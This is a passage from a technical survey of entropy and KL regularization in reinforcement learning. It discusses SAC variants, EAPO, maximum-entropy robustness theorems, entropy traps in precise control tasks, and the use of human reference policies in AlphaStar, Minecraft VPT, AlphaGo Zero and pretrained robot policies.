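The same thing happened to a simulated two-legged walker that had to cross uneven ground. After about a million steps, SAC's walker had learned to do the splits and stay there, collecting entropy rewards until the time limit. The entropy reward stopped being positive after about 1.2 million steps, but at 2 million the walker still had trouble unlearning this behaviour. SACLite and SACZero recovered quickly. Here the entropy reward helped cause the kind of stuck behaviour that entropy regularization is meant to prevent.

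Yu and colleagues then compared the three versions on a much wider range of tasks, with nine runs of each and the same settings for all versions of a task:

- On Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah, SAC and SACLite performed almost equally well.
- On eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots, SACLite was much better on three and about the same on the other five.
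- On two of four robot-arm tasks, pushing a box and picking one up, SAC was much worse than SACLite.
- On six navigation tasks with safety limits, SAC learned more slowly. On the two that involved pushing an object, it still exceeded the limit after five million steps.

The robot-arm tasks never end early, so reward inflation should not affect them. Yu and colleagues suggest two other causes. The entropy reward keeps changing as τ changes, so the Q-networks have a moving target. It can also distract from the task by making some actions look better than they are. Subtracting the average fixes only the first problem. SACZero matched SACLite at pushing a box, which suggests that the moving target was the problem there. It did worse at picking one up, which suggests that distraction also played a part.

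The results for Hopper and the other walking robots are especially informative because SAC became known for its performance on tasks like these. If removing the entropy reward barely changes the result, the two-room preference cannot explain much of SAC's success there. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) similarly concludes that, for an on-policy method that learns from images, using entropy only in the policy update generally works well and is easier to tune.

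But SACLite still has an entropy term, so its success doesn't show that randomness is unimportant. On the hardest walking course, SACLite did worse when τ started at 0.1 instead of 1, which suggests that strong early randomness helped. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) removed entropy from both places on Atari games. The standard version of SAC for finite lists of actions did not perform well without it, but several versions with different policy updates did. Without any entropy term, the policies in those versions also stayed considerably more random when they were updated ten steps at a time instead of one. Whether an algorithm needs an entropy term therefore depends partly on how the rest of it updates the policy.

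### Planning only a few steps ahead

A maximum-entropy objective may still be useful if the agent does not plan for entropy too far into the future. Choe and Kim (2025), in *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, tested this with EAPO, an extension of PPO and of TRPO, a related algorithm. EAPO predicts future reward and future entropy separately, computes an advantage for each and combines them:

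A_total = A_reward + τ · A_entropy

The entropy term has its own discount factor, γ_H. At γ_H = 0, the method reduces to an ordinary entropy bonus. At 0.99, it counts entropy over about the next 100 steps, and at 0.8 over only about five.

A small grid shows why the horizon matters. The shortest route to the goal takes 10 steps, and Choe and Kim measured the average route after training at three temperatures:

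| | τ = 0.002 | τ = 0.003 | τ = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with entropy added to the reward | 10.0 | 147.6 | 205.6 |
| EAPO, γ_H = 0.99 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 252.2 |
| EAPO, γ_H = 0.9 | 10.1 | 10.7 | 11.8 |

With entropy simply added to the reward, raising the temperature τ from 0.002 to 0.003 turned an almost deterministic agent into one that wandered. With the shorter horizon, the agent took varied but direct routes at all three temperatures.

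Choe and Kim then tested agents on 16 Procgen games, which generate new levels automatically. They trained on 200 levels and tested on 100 unseen ones, using ten seeds each for EAPO and PPO. On a normalised scale, EAPO with γ_H = 0.8 scored 0.54 on the unseen levels, compared with 0.42 for PPO with the better of two entropy weights. A discrete version of SAC, run with five seeds, scored only 0.11 and did especially badly in games where an agent can keep moving without earning anything. The 95% confidence intervals for EAPO and PPO overlap slightly, and Choe and Kim tuned their settings on three of the 16 games, including two where EAPO gained a lot, but EAPO had the higher average in most games. EAPO's more random version did better than its less random one on the unseen levels but not on the training levels, so part of the benefit was better generalisation.

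On a grid where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, EAPO succeeded with all ten seeds and PPO with three. The PPO agents' entropy weights were 100 and 1,000 times EAPO's temperature of 0.00001, so the test doesn't show how PPO would do with a much weaker bonus. Choe and Kim suggest that EAPO underestimates the entropy of routes it has already tried, which would make new routes look more attractive. If so, EAPO would act partly as a novelty bonus. Both algorithms were very sensitive to their other settings.

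On four simulated walking robots, EAPO matched or beat PPO, but the gains were modest and the best γ_H varied between robots. These results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, because both show that a long-range entropy reward can overwhelm the task reward, and EAPO's gains came mostly from games with clear endings, where a short horizon limits this effect.

### What the robustness theorem proves

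Entropy may also help after training, when conditions change. An agent that has learned many ways to reach a goal can still succeed if something blocks one of them. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) formalized this intuition in two theorems in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*.

The first concerns changes to the reward. For any policy that gives every action some probability, the maximum-entropy objective equals the policy's worst-case return over a set of similar reward functions. An imagined adversary sees the policy and picks the most damaging function in the set, but is limited in how much it can lower rewards. A policy that relies on one action is vulnerable because the adversary can concentrate on lowering the reward for that action.

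The second theorem concerns changes to the environment, such as a heavier object or a slippery floor, and its guarantee is weaker. To do well on a reward r when the environment may change, the agent has to train on a different, more pessimistic reward:

r_train = (1/T) · log r + H(s′|s,a)

Here T is the length of the episode, and the last term is the entropy of the environment's response. The logarithm makes very low rewards count heavily, because a drop from 1 to 0.1 reduces it by as much as a drop from 0.1 to 0.01. Training on r_train maximises a lower bound on the worst-case result for r. Eysenbach and Levine say that the agent is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. So if someone trains SAC on an ordinary reward, this theorem gives no guarantee for that reward.

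The theorem also requires positive rewards and, in general, knowledge of how random the environment is in each state. If that randomness is the same everywhere, the entropy term is constant and can be ignored. When the set of actions is finite, the adversary's budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over an episode, so a higher temperature protects against larger changes. But the guarantee is a lower bound, which can be far below the actual result, and it covers a different set of changes from those engineers usually consider.

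Eysenbach and Levine trained SAC and TD3 on tasks such as pushing a puck to a goal, and then added an obstacle. TD3 always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while SAC often went round it. When the researchers knocked the puck off course partway through an attempt, only the agent with the highest entropy weight withstood the larger disturbances. In another test, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the most damaging way to move the hole. The standard and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded almost every time after small shifts. Only the maximum-entropy policy still worked at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither worked after larger shifts.

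Adding the same amount of noise everywhere was a poor substitute for a maximum-entropy policy. On a navigation task, the noise helped a deterministic policy get around a new obstacle, but only by sending the agent into areas with heavy penalties. The maximum-entropy policy was precise near those areas and more random elsewhere.

Yu and colleagues repeated a version of that navigation task with SACLite, which doesn't reward future entropy but whose policy, like SAC's, can vary its randomness from state to state. After they added an unfamiliar obstacle, SAC averaged 9.46 points over 500 attempts and SACLite averaged 9.68. SACLite coped with the obstacle at least as well as SAC, though this was only one simple task.

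## Precise control: when rewarding randomness picks the wrong policy

The robots in those robustness tests usually had several ways to reach the goal, but some control tasks have only one, with almost no room for error. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that a maximum-entropy objective can favour the wrong policy on such tasks.

The opening example is a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, that has to follow a simple path. In a simplified simulation, the two rotors off the line of flight produce no thrust, and the agent controls only the overall thrust and the forward tilt. SAC learns this version quickly. In a realistic simulation, the agent sets all four rotor speeds separately, and SAC fails every time, while PPO can succeed from the same starting point.

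The realistic version requires more precision, but it also has twice as many controls, so comparing the two versions doesn't show which difference causes the failure. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a problem small enough to solve by hand.

### A narrow win against a comfortable loss

The agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. In either state, the agent picks a second number from the same range, and the episode ends. In the good state, it receives a reward of 1 if the second number is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it always receives −1.

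An agent that maximises reward should enter the good state and pick a number near zero. PPO learned to do this, but SAC, with a temperature τ of 1, learned to enter the bad state and lose 1 every time.

The soft values (average reward plus τ times entropy) explain why. A uniform choice over a range of length L has an entropy of log L. To earn the reward in the good state, the agent has to stay within a range of length 0.2, where its entropy is at most log 0.2, or −1.61. In the bad state it can use the whole range, for an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. Ignoring discounting, this gives:

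| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Reward when the agent acts well | 1 | −1 |
| Highest entropy while doing so | −1.61 | 0.69 |
| Soft value at τ = 1 | −0.61 | −0.31 |
| Soft value at τ = 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.65 |
| Soft value at τ = 0.2 | 0.68 | −0.86 |

At τ = 1 the bad state is worth more. The preference flips where the two soft values are equal:

1 + τ log 0.2 = −1 + τ log 2

τ = 2 / log 10 ≈ 0.87

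The 2 is the difference in reward, and the 10 is how many times wider the agent's range is in the bad state. The safe temperature therefore depends on how much precision the task requires. If the agent had to set four controls this precisely at once, the range would be 10⁴ times wider in the bad state and the flip would come at a temperature of 0.22, or 0.07 with twelve controls. Someone tuning a real robot rarely knows how narrow the safe range is.

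The shape of the policy also matters. At τ = 1, the ideal maximum-entropy policy would still enter the good state about 42% of the time, but SAC's single-peaked Gaussian policy settled in the middle of the wrong half. A Gaussian must be very narrow to keep its tails out of the −20 region, so it has less entropy than a uniform choice over the safe range. The preference therefore flips at a temperature of about 0.73 for a Gaussian policy, instead of 0.87.

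Lowering the temperature reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues prove that at any positive temperature, there is some reward for the bad state that makes the agent prefer it to the good state. At τ = 0.2, a bad state with a reward of −1 would do no harm, but the agent would still prefer one with a reward of 0.6 to the good state. It would then give up 0.4 in reward instead of 2.

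### A wrong optimum is different from a failed search

In most of the earlier failures, the agent missed a better policy that would have scored higher on its own objective. Here SAC has found the policy its objective favours, so more data, better exploration or an exact gradient would only reinforce the wrong choice.

An agent trained only to maximize reward can fail on the same problem for a different reason. Before training, an agent picking numbers at random averages −17.9 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, so it may learn to avoid the good state before it has learned how to act there. PPO avoided this in the experiment. An agent that didn't would have converged prematurely, and keeping its first choice random for longer could help, whereas the remedy for SAC at τ = 1 is to put less weight on entropy.

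If a better policy is available, perhaps from PPO, scoring both policies on the full objective, including entropy, distinguishes the two kinds of failure. The search failed if the better policy scores higher, and the objective is at fault if it scores lower.

Rewarding future entropy, rather than randomness in general, causes the wrong policy in the toy problem. With an ordinary entropy bonus and the same τ = 1, the agent would leave the safe range in the good state less than once in 100 million attempts, because the penalty is so large. When choosing between the states, it would compare a reward of 1 with a reward of −1 and enter the good one about 88% of the time.

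### Adding the trap to any problem

Zhang and colleagues generalise the example with a construction they call an entropic bifurcation extension. It starts from any problem with continuous actions and any state in it:

1. Between that state and each state that can follow it, insert a new intermediate state.
2. Divide the actions in the intermediate state into two ranges. One leads on to the original next state, and the other ends the episode.
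3. Choose the widths of the ranges and the reward for ending the episode so that the intermediate state has whatever soft value is wanted.

A maximum-entropy agent chooses actions according to the soft values of what follows, so whoever sets those values controls its choice. By the theorem, they can make the best maximum-entropy policy follow any distribution over actions at the chosen state without changing its behaviour in the other original states. A small extra reward for continuing makes up for the delay, so the policy that maximizes reward alone also stays the same.

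Applying the construction to every state at once produces a problem in which the optimal maximum-entropy policy earns as little as the worst policy in the original problem. The proof compares the optimal policies directly and assumes nothing about neural networks, sampling or training time.

Like the exponentially slow chain of states in the section on the grid world, this is a constructed worst case. It proves that no general guarantee is possible, but it doesn't show how often real tasks contain such traps. Zhang and colleagues argue that they arise naturally wherever a machine operates close to instability. At a critical moment, only a few actions keep the machine under control. Once control is lost, every action leads to a similarly poor result, so the policy can act randomly and collect the entropy bonus without doing much worse at the task.

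### A car, a quadrotor and a walking robot

Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in three tasks with realistic physics. A car had to follow a curved track at high speed, the quadrotor had to follow its path, and a four-legged robot with eight joints had to walk. They compared SAC at τ = 0.2 with PPO without an entropy bonus, using five random seeds, and SAC did worse on all three tasks.

They then trained a second pair of Q-networks alongside SAC's own, using the same stored data but no entropy reward. These networks had no influence on the policy. At a moment when the car was about to leave the track, SAC's soft Q-values were high across a broad region of actions, and the action it chose took the car further off course. The networks without entropy gave high values only to a small region, which contained PPO's learned action of braking and steering back. On the quadrotor, SAC failed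 to push upwards against gravity, while the networks without entropy gave higher values to actions close to PPO's, which gave the rear rotor more thrust.

This is the best evidence that SAC wasn't simply short of data, because the same data were enough to identify the right action once the entropy reward was removed. But it comes from a few selected moments, and Zhang and colleagues don't show the same comparison for the walking robot.

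They also tested the explanation with a modified algorithm, SAC-AdaEnt, which samples several actions in each state and compares their Q-values with and without entropy. If the two sets differ too much, it updates the policy with the values that exclude entropy. Otherwise it uses the usual soft values. The table gives average scores with the standard deviation between runs. Higher is better, and scores on the first two tasks are negative because the rewards are mostly penalties.

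| | Car | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, τ = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, learned temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

On the quadrotor, SAC-AdaEnt roughly halved the penalty and made the runs much more consistent. On the car, the improvement was smaller than the spread between runs, so it is less certain. The same change helped soft Q-learning on both tasks, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to SAC.

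The learned temperature improved performance on the car but worsened it on the quadrotor. It applies one weight to every state and adjusts that weight based on how random the policy is, regardless of whether the randomness does any harm.

SAC-AdaEnt is more a test of the explanation than a practical method. Zhang and colleagues warn that comparing the two sets of values properly requires knowing them across the whole range of actions, which is unrealistic for a robot with many joints. A simpler option is SACLite, the variant Yu and colleagues had already tested, which leaves entropy out of the Q-values everywhere. SAC-AdaEnt in effect switches to SACLite in the states where entropy looks misleading.

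### Less entropy, or a better set-up?

If the temperature is the problem, it can start low or fall during training. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that provably converges as the temperature goes to zero, for general problems as well as bandits. The timing still matters in practice. In the toy problem, the temperature would have to fall below the flip point while the agent still visited the good state often enough to learn from it.

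In *Mind Your Entropy*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) predicted reward and entropy with separate networks and set a budget for the entropy of a whole episode. For most robots, the budget was the standard target scaled up to the length of an episode. For Humanoid and Walker2d, which fall over easily when they act at random, they made the budget 20 times as negative, which pushes the policy to be almost deterministic. Their algorithm scored 7,780 on Walker2d, compared with 6,424 for the algorithm it was built on. It also improved the score on Ant from 7,086 to 8,640 with the standard budget, so the lower budget can't be the only reason for the improvements.

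SAC can also lose to PPO for more mundane reasons, such as action limits that are too wide. *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator* (Raffin, 2025) describes a four-legged robot that PPO could train in minutes and SAC could not train at all. The simulator accepted actions from −100 to 100, although a trained PPO policy almost never went beyond ±5. PPO starts with small actions whatever the limits are, but SAC scales its actions to fill the allowed range, so its robots thrashed about from the first step. SAC learned the task after Raffin tightened the limits, used a network like PPO's and started the temperature at 0.006. It was still slower and less consistent than PPO and scored slightly lower.

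Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, extended this to seven walking robots on rough ground. They derived the action limits from each robot's joints, started with a narrow bell curve of actions (σ = 0.15), stopped treating running out of time as a failure, and trained the Q-networks on rewards from five steps at a time. With these changes, SAC matched PPO on the four-legged robots and beat it on the two humanoids, using reward functions designed for PPO. SAC's results still varied more between seeds than PPO's.

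So when SAC performs worse than PPO, a misleading objective is only one possible cause, and the action limits are worth checking first. But these results don't refute Zhang and colleagues, because the tasks are different and Sabatini and colleagues started the temperature at 0.001, which is 1/200 of the value that failed on the quadrotor. Reward scales also differ, so the two temperatures aren't directly comparable, but the toy problem is also a reason to start low. Sabatini and colleagues say that when entropy helps and when it hurts is still an open question.

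*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger counter-evidence. Its version of SAC outperformed PPO across more than 60 tasks, with some of the largest gains on tasks where robot hands manipulate objects and precision presumably matters. It did this with a higher entropy target than SAC's usual one, corresponding to σ = 0.15 rather than about 0.09. It also divides the rewards by a running measure of the size of the returns. This rescaling does not remove the bias, but it makes the effect of a given temperature more similar across tasks. Kim and colleagues also used larger networks, far more data and several techniques to stabilise the Q-values, so their results do not isolate the effect of entropy.

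### When the bias is worth having

Zhang and colleagues say their analysis does not make maximum-entropy methods unsuitable for control in general. SAC beat PPO in three of their six environments, which they attribute to the same distortion of the Q-values. In one task, the goal was behind a wall. PPO moved towards the goal, stopped in front of the wall and became less and less random, although a single large step to either side would have cleared it. SAC's soft values drew it towards the ends of the wall. On Hopper, SAC leaned forwards at a point where the values without entropy were higher for a more stable pose, and this risk led to better performance later in training. PPO had no entropy bonus in these tests, so they don't show whether a small bonus would have helped it get past the wall.

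A preference for forgiving states can also be correct once the robot leaves the simulator. In the toy problem, suppose wear or wind pushes the agent's second number out of the safe range with probability p. The good state's average reward is then 1 − 21p, which is better than a certain loss of 1 only when p is below about 9.5%. A policy trained only for reward in a perfect simulator would enter the good state anyway, whereas the maximum-entropy policy gives up some reward in the simulator for protection it may need outside.

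## AlphaStar and a Minecraft agent: staying near human play instead of near random play

Entropy regularization pulls a policy towards random behaviour, which is little help when nearly all random behaviour is useless. In the video games StarCraft II and Minecraft, a player needs long, coordinated sequences of actions to achieve anything. AlphaStar and the Minecraft agent therefore each started from a policy that imitated human players, and training penalised them for moving away from it.

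### Replacing random play with a reference policy

Recall that an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards uniformly random choice:

H(π) = log|A| − KL(π‖u)

where u is the uniform policy and |A| is the number of actions. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly treats maximum-entropy methods as a special case of KL regularization in which the reference is the same in every state. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) questions whether uniform choice is a sensible reference when there are many possible actions, and explores learned alternatives.

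With a reference policy π_ref in place of u, the objective becomes

J(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the best policy for a bandit in a few lines. They start with a candidate,

π\*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting this into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives

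J(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The term β log Z does not depend on π, and the last KL divergence is zero only when π = π\*, so the candidate π\* is the optimum. With a uniform reference, it reduces to the exp(r/τ) rule. With many steps, a Q-value that includes future penalties replaces r. The same kind of penalty is common in language-model training.

The reference now has a lasting influence on which actions the policy takes. Suppose one action earns 1.0 and another earns 0.8. The table shows how often the best policy chooses the better action.

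| Reference policy's probability for the better action | Probability at the optimum, β = 0.1 | Probability at the optimum, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (uniform) | 88% | 99.995% |
| 5% | 28% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 95.7% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0007% | 2.2% |

An action that people rarely take stays rare unless its reward is high enough to overcome the penalty, and an action with zero probability under the reference stays at zero. If two actions earn the same reward and people choose them 70% and 30% of the time, the optimal policy keeps that split, whereas an entropy bonus would make it 50/50. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) points out that such a penalty discourages exploration wherever the reference is nearly deterministic.

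A KL penalty also does not immediately help an action that the policy rarely takes. It changes the effective reward to r(a) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), and the extra term is zero while the policy still matches the reference. In the earlier three-action example, an entropy bonus helped the best action gain probability from the first step. A KL penalty toward the starting policy would have no effect at that step, and the second-best action would still gain probability more than twice as fast as the best one. If the best action later fell to a tenth of its original probability, the penalty would add 0.23 to its reward at β = 0.1. The penalty therefore helps preserve existing behaviour more than it helps discover new behaviour.

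### Why random exploration fails in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy their opponents' buildings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, an agent that chooses among about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. A game involves thousands of actions, and the main reward comes only at the end: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

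Uniform choice is a very poor reference when there are so many actions. In a one-step problem where one of 10²⁶ actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, τ would have to be below 0.017 for the optimal policy to choose the good action even half the time. If a human reference gave that action a probability of 1%, β could be as high as 0.22 for the same result.

Vinyals and colleagues give an example of how an agent could settle on a strategy too early. Suppose it has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more games, so training discourages aircraft. To discover that aircraft can work, it would have to build them and use them well over thousands of steps. Random exploration is very unlikely to do this, and more of it would mostly lead to more losses with aircraft, which would discourage them further.

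AlphaStar therefore began by imitating people. The researchers trained it on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. The resulting policy ranked above 84% of human players before any reinforcement learning. It could build every unit in the game, and its play varied considerably between games.

Human games continued to influence the agent during reinforcement learning. A KL penalty discouraged it from moving away from the imitation policy. The researchers also gave it a summary of a strategy from a human game, such as the first 20 units and buildings, and sometimes rewarded it for following that strategy. An agent can learn to use aircraft this way even while using them still loses games. The training loss included an ordinary entropy bonus as well as the KL penalty.

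The researchers measured the effect of human data by training agents in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. The ratings below use an Elo scale on which a player that never acts scores 0.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and human strategy summaries | 1,540 |

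The agent without human data scored below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which was rated 418. Reinforcement learning added 464 points to the imitation policy with the KL penalty, but only 84 without it. Much of the benefit of human data therefore came from continuing to use it during training. These runs were much shorter than the main one, so they do not show how far an agent without human data could eventually get.

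### Opponents that keep strategies varied

An agent that plays only against its latest self can go round in circles, because strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar in a league with three kinds of agents:

- Main agents play against themselves and past members of the league, especially those they have trouble beating.
- Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents.
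- League exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league.

The league regularly saves frozen copies of these agents as future opponents, so a main agent that gives up a useful defence will keep meeting opponents that exploit the gap. This rewards versatility that helps the agent win, whereas an entropy bonus rewards variety whether or not it helps.

The exploiters can also escape premature convergence, because the training program resets them to the imitation policy. It resets a main exploiter every time the league saves a copy of it, and a league exploiter 25% of the time. An exploiter that has specialised in one strategy can then start again from a broad range of human strategies instead of having to recover them through random actions.

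In the simplified setting, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. In a separate comparison of ways to choose opponents, an agent trained only against its current self had a rating of 1,519, but its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%. Adding past opponents raised that win rate to 71% but the rating only to 1,540, so most of this forgetting would not have shown in the rating alone.

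After 44 days of training, the full system ranked above 99.8% of human players. That result does not show how much the human data, the league and the large amount of computing power each contributed.

### A Minecraft agent that learned from videos

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second. Their goal was for it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, starting with nothing, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. The agent has to collect wood, make tools, mine iron, smelt it in a furnace and find diamonds deep underground.

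Online videos show what happens on screen, but not which keys the player pressed. The researchers first trained a model to infer the key presses and mouse movements, using about 2,000 hours of play by paid contractors. They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a policy to imitate the actions. This policy, the foundation model, could gather wood and occasionally make a crafting table. They then trained it further to imitate play in videos about the early part of the game, which produced the early-game model.

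Breaking a log takes 60 consecutive attack actions. A random policy that presses attack half the time has about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of doing this. A policy that presses attack 99% of the time succeeds in about 55% of attempts, but at 90% the success rate drops to 0.2%. A modest increase in randomness at each step can therefore destroy a skill that depends on many steps.

Baker and colleagues replaced the entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward the imitation policy. When an agent doesn't yet know which action is better, an entropy bonus encourages it to choose uniformly. They wanted it to act like the imitation policy instead, because human habits are much more likely to lead to useful behavior.

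Another worry was that the agent would forget skills before they became useful. The foundation model had been trained on human play that included smelting iron, but it never completed the whole sequence by itself. Training it to collect wood could damage its ability to use a furnace long before it had any iron to smelt.

Baker and colleagues put the imitation policy first in the KL penalty, as KL(π_ref‖π), whereas the derivation above uses KL(π‖π_ref). Their order penalizes the loss of rare skills more strongly. Suppose the imitation policy takes a useful action 1% of the time, and training cuts this to one in a million. The divergence is 0.082 nats in their order but only 0.010 nats in the other, and in their order it grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero. With their order, however, the exact exp(r/β) formula no longer applies, and an action that the reference never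 takes can gain probability if its reward is high enough.

The weight had to be high enough to protect the agent's skills but low enough to let it improve its reward. The researchers started at 0.2 and multiplied the weight by 0.9995 after each iteration, which halves it about every 1,400 iterations. This eventually let the agent move as far from human behaviour as it needed to earn more reward.

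The agent earned rewards for each item on the way to the pickaxe. The four main runs had very different results:

| Starting policy | Regularization | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Entropy bonus, weight 0.01 | Almost no reward; never reliably collected logs |
| Foundation model | KL penalty | Reward near 13; mined iron ore and made furnaces, but did not smelt iron |
| Early-game model | None | Stalled after about 100,000 episodes; made only early items such as planks and crafting tables |
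| Early-game model | KL penalty | Reward of 25; made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

The last agent also made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found diamonds in 15%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

The early-game model's extra imitation training had improved existing skills without producing any visibly new ones. Yet the agent reached diamonds when reinforcement learning started from this model, and failed to smelt iron when it started from the foundation model. Baker and colleagues suggest that the foundation model's probability of smelting was too low for reinforcement learning to build on.

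The evidence for the KL penalty is limited because Baker and colleagues ran each setting only once and used a lower learning rate for the run without the penalty. They had tried five rates for that run, and at the standard rate the agent did not even learn to collect logs. They suspect that the penalty allows a higher learning rate by preventing large early changes to the policy. Its benefit may therefore come partly from more stable training, not only from helping the agent remember skills it needs later.

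None of the four runs combined a pretrained policy with an entropy bonus, so they also don't show directly that the bonus would have erased the policy's skills. In a small Stanford student project, high entropy bonuses did erase expert skill from Atari policies cloned from expert play, but this is only weak evidence about much larger agents.

### The cost of human habits

A human reference also passes on habits unrelated to good play. Minecraft players do nothing in 35% of frames, perhaps because they are waiting or have gone to get a drink. Baker and colleagues found in early experiments that their imitation policy did nothing far more often, sometimes in over 95% of frames, so they removed many of the players' pauses from the training data.

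AlphaStar could do some things that human players can't, such as select any group of units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, and they attribute this to its training on human data. This made its matches against people fairer, but staying close to human play could also keep an agent from using a better strategy that humans had never tried.

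When the researchers removed the human-like limit on how quickly AlphaStar could act, its rating fell from 1,540 to 1,392. They suggest the faster agent may have spent its training refining small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies.

### How AlphaGo Zero managed without human play

In Go, AlphaGo Zero started from random play and surpassed the agents that started from human games. DeepMind (2017) called it arguably the strongest Go player in history. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

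DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human moves. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human data. AlphaGo Master also used handcrafted information about the game, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of starting from human data.

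AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because it did not have to rely on its policy's own samples. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The search chose which move to examine by adding its estimated value to an exploration term proportional to

P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

where P(a) is the network's probability for the move and N(a) is how often the search has already tried it. After 1,600 visits, a move with a probability of 1% that the search had never tried would have an exploration term about 17 times that of a 90% move it had tried 1,500 times. In practice, the search would normally try the rare move well before then. Under plain policy gradient, by contrast, an action at 1% receives an update 90 times weaker than one at 90% with the same advantage.

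The network then learned to imitate the search's choices, which were usually much stronger than its own, and the improved network made the next search stronger. To keep the search from overlooking moves, Silver and colleagues also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. The search could still reject a bad move after examining it, so they could encourage exploration without rewarding the final policy for being random.

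Self-play gave the agent opponents of similar strength throughout training. Even a game between two random players has a winner, so the agent had useful rewards from the first games and did not need to discover a long plan before it could learn.

StarCraft II also allows self-play, but AlphaStar achieved little in a short run without human data. Go has at most 362 choices per move, including passing, both players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple to simulate exactly. AlphaStar had far more choices, could not see everything its opponent was doing, and learned without this kind of search. Silver and colleagues warn that human data can impose a ceiling on performance, but reaching that ceiling may still be difficult without a good search method.

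### Pretrained robots face the same limits

Robots also increasingly start from policies that imitate human demonstrations. These policies can be too narrow for further learning, because a demonstration usually shows only one way to do a task. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proves that in some cases, reinforcement learning cannot reach the demonstrator's level unless the starting policy gives enough probability to the demonstrator's actions. Giving them enough probability does not guarantee that the robot will learn quickly. The paper's method broadens the policy during pretraining without worsening its initial performance, and it improves later learning in simulation and on real robots.

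*TMRL* (2026) makes the breadth adjustable. During pretraining, it adds varying amounts of noise to the information the policy receives, such as camera images. With more noise, the policy imitates less precisely and produces a wider range of actions. During reinforcement learning, the robot then learns how much of this variation to use. Real robots learned complex manipulation tasks in under an hour with this method.

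Keeping a policy close to a reference policy can also work better than imitating the demonstrations the reference was trained on. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested OpenVLA, a large pretrained model that controls robots from images and written instructions. PPO with a KL penalty towards the pretrained policy did better throughout training than plain PPO or PPO with continued imitation of recorded actions. One possible reason is that a recorded action shows only what the demonstrator did, while the reference policy also assigns probabilities to the alternatives.

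The strength of the penalty can vary by state. *From Prior to Pro* (2026) keeps the robot close to its pretrained policy in states where that policy already does well, and relaxes the penalty only where the robot has found something better. *LASER* (2026) instead adds an entropy bonus but restricts the policy to behaviour that the demonstrations support. On 20 simulated tasks with cubes, this performed significantly better than the same restriction without the bonus. Entropy can therefore still help a pretrained policy when it spreads probability among plausible actions instead of all possible ones.

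These methods mostly refine or recombine behaviour that the starting policy can already produce. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) tried to broaden exploration by starting the robot from a wider range of situations. Performance fell as the situations became more varied, and the added variety could not recover behaviours that the initial policy was unable to produce.

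## Language models on checkable problems: why entropy falls and what slows the fall

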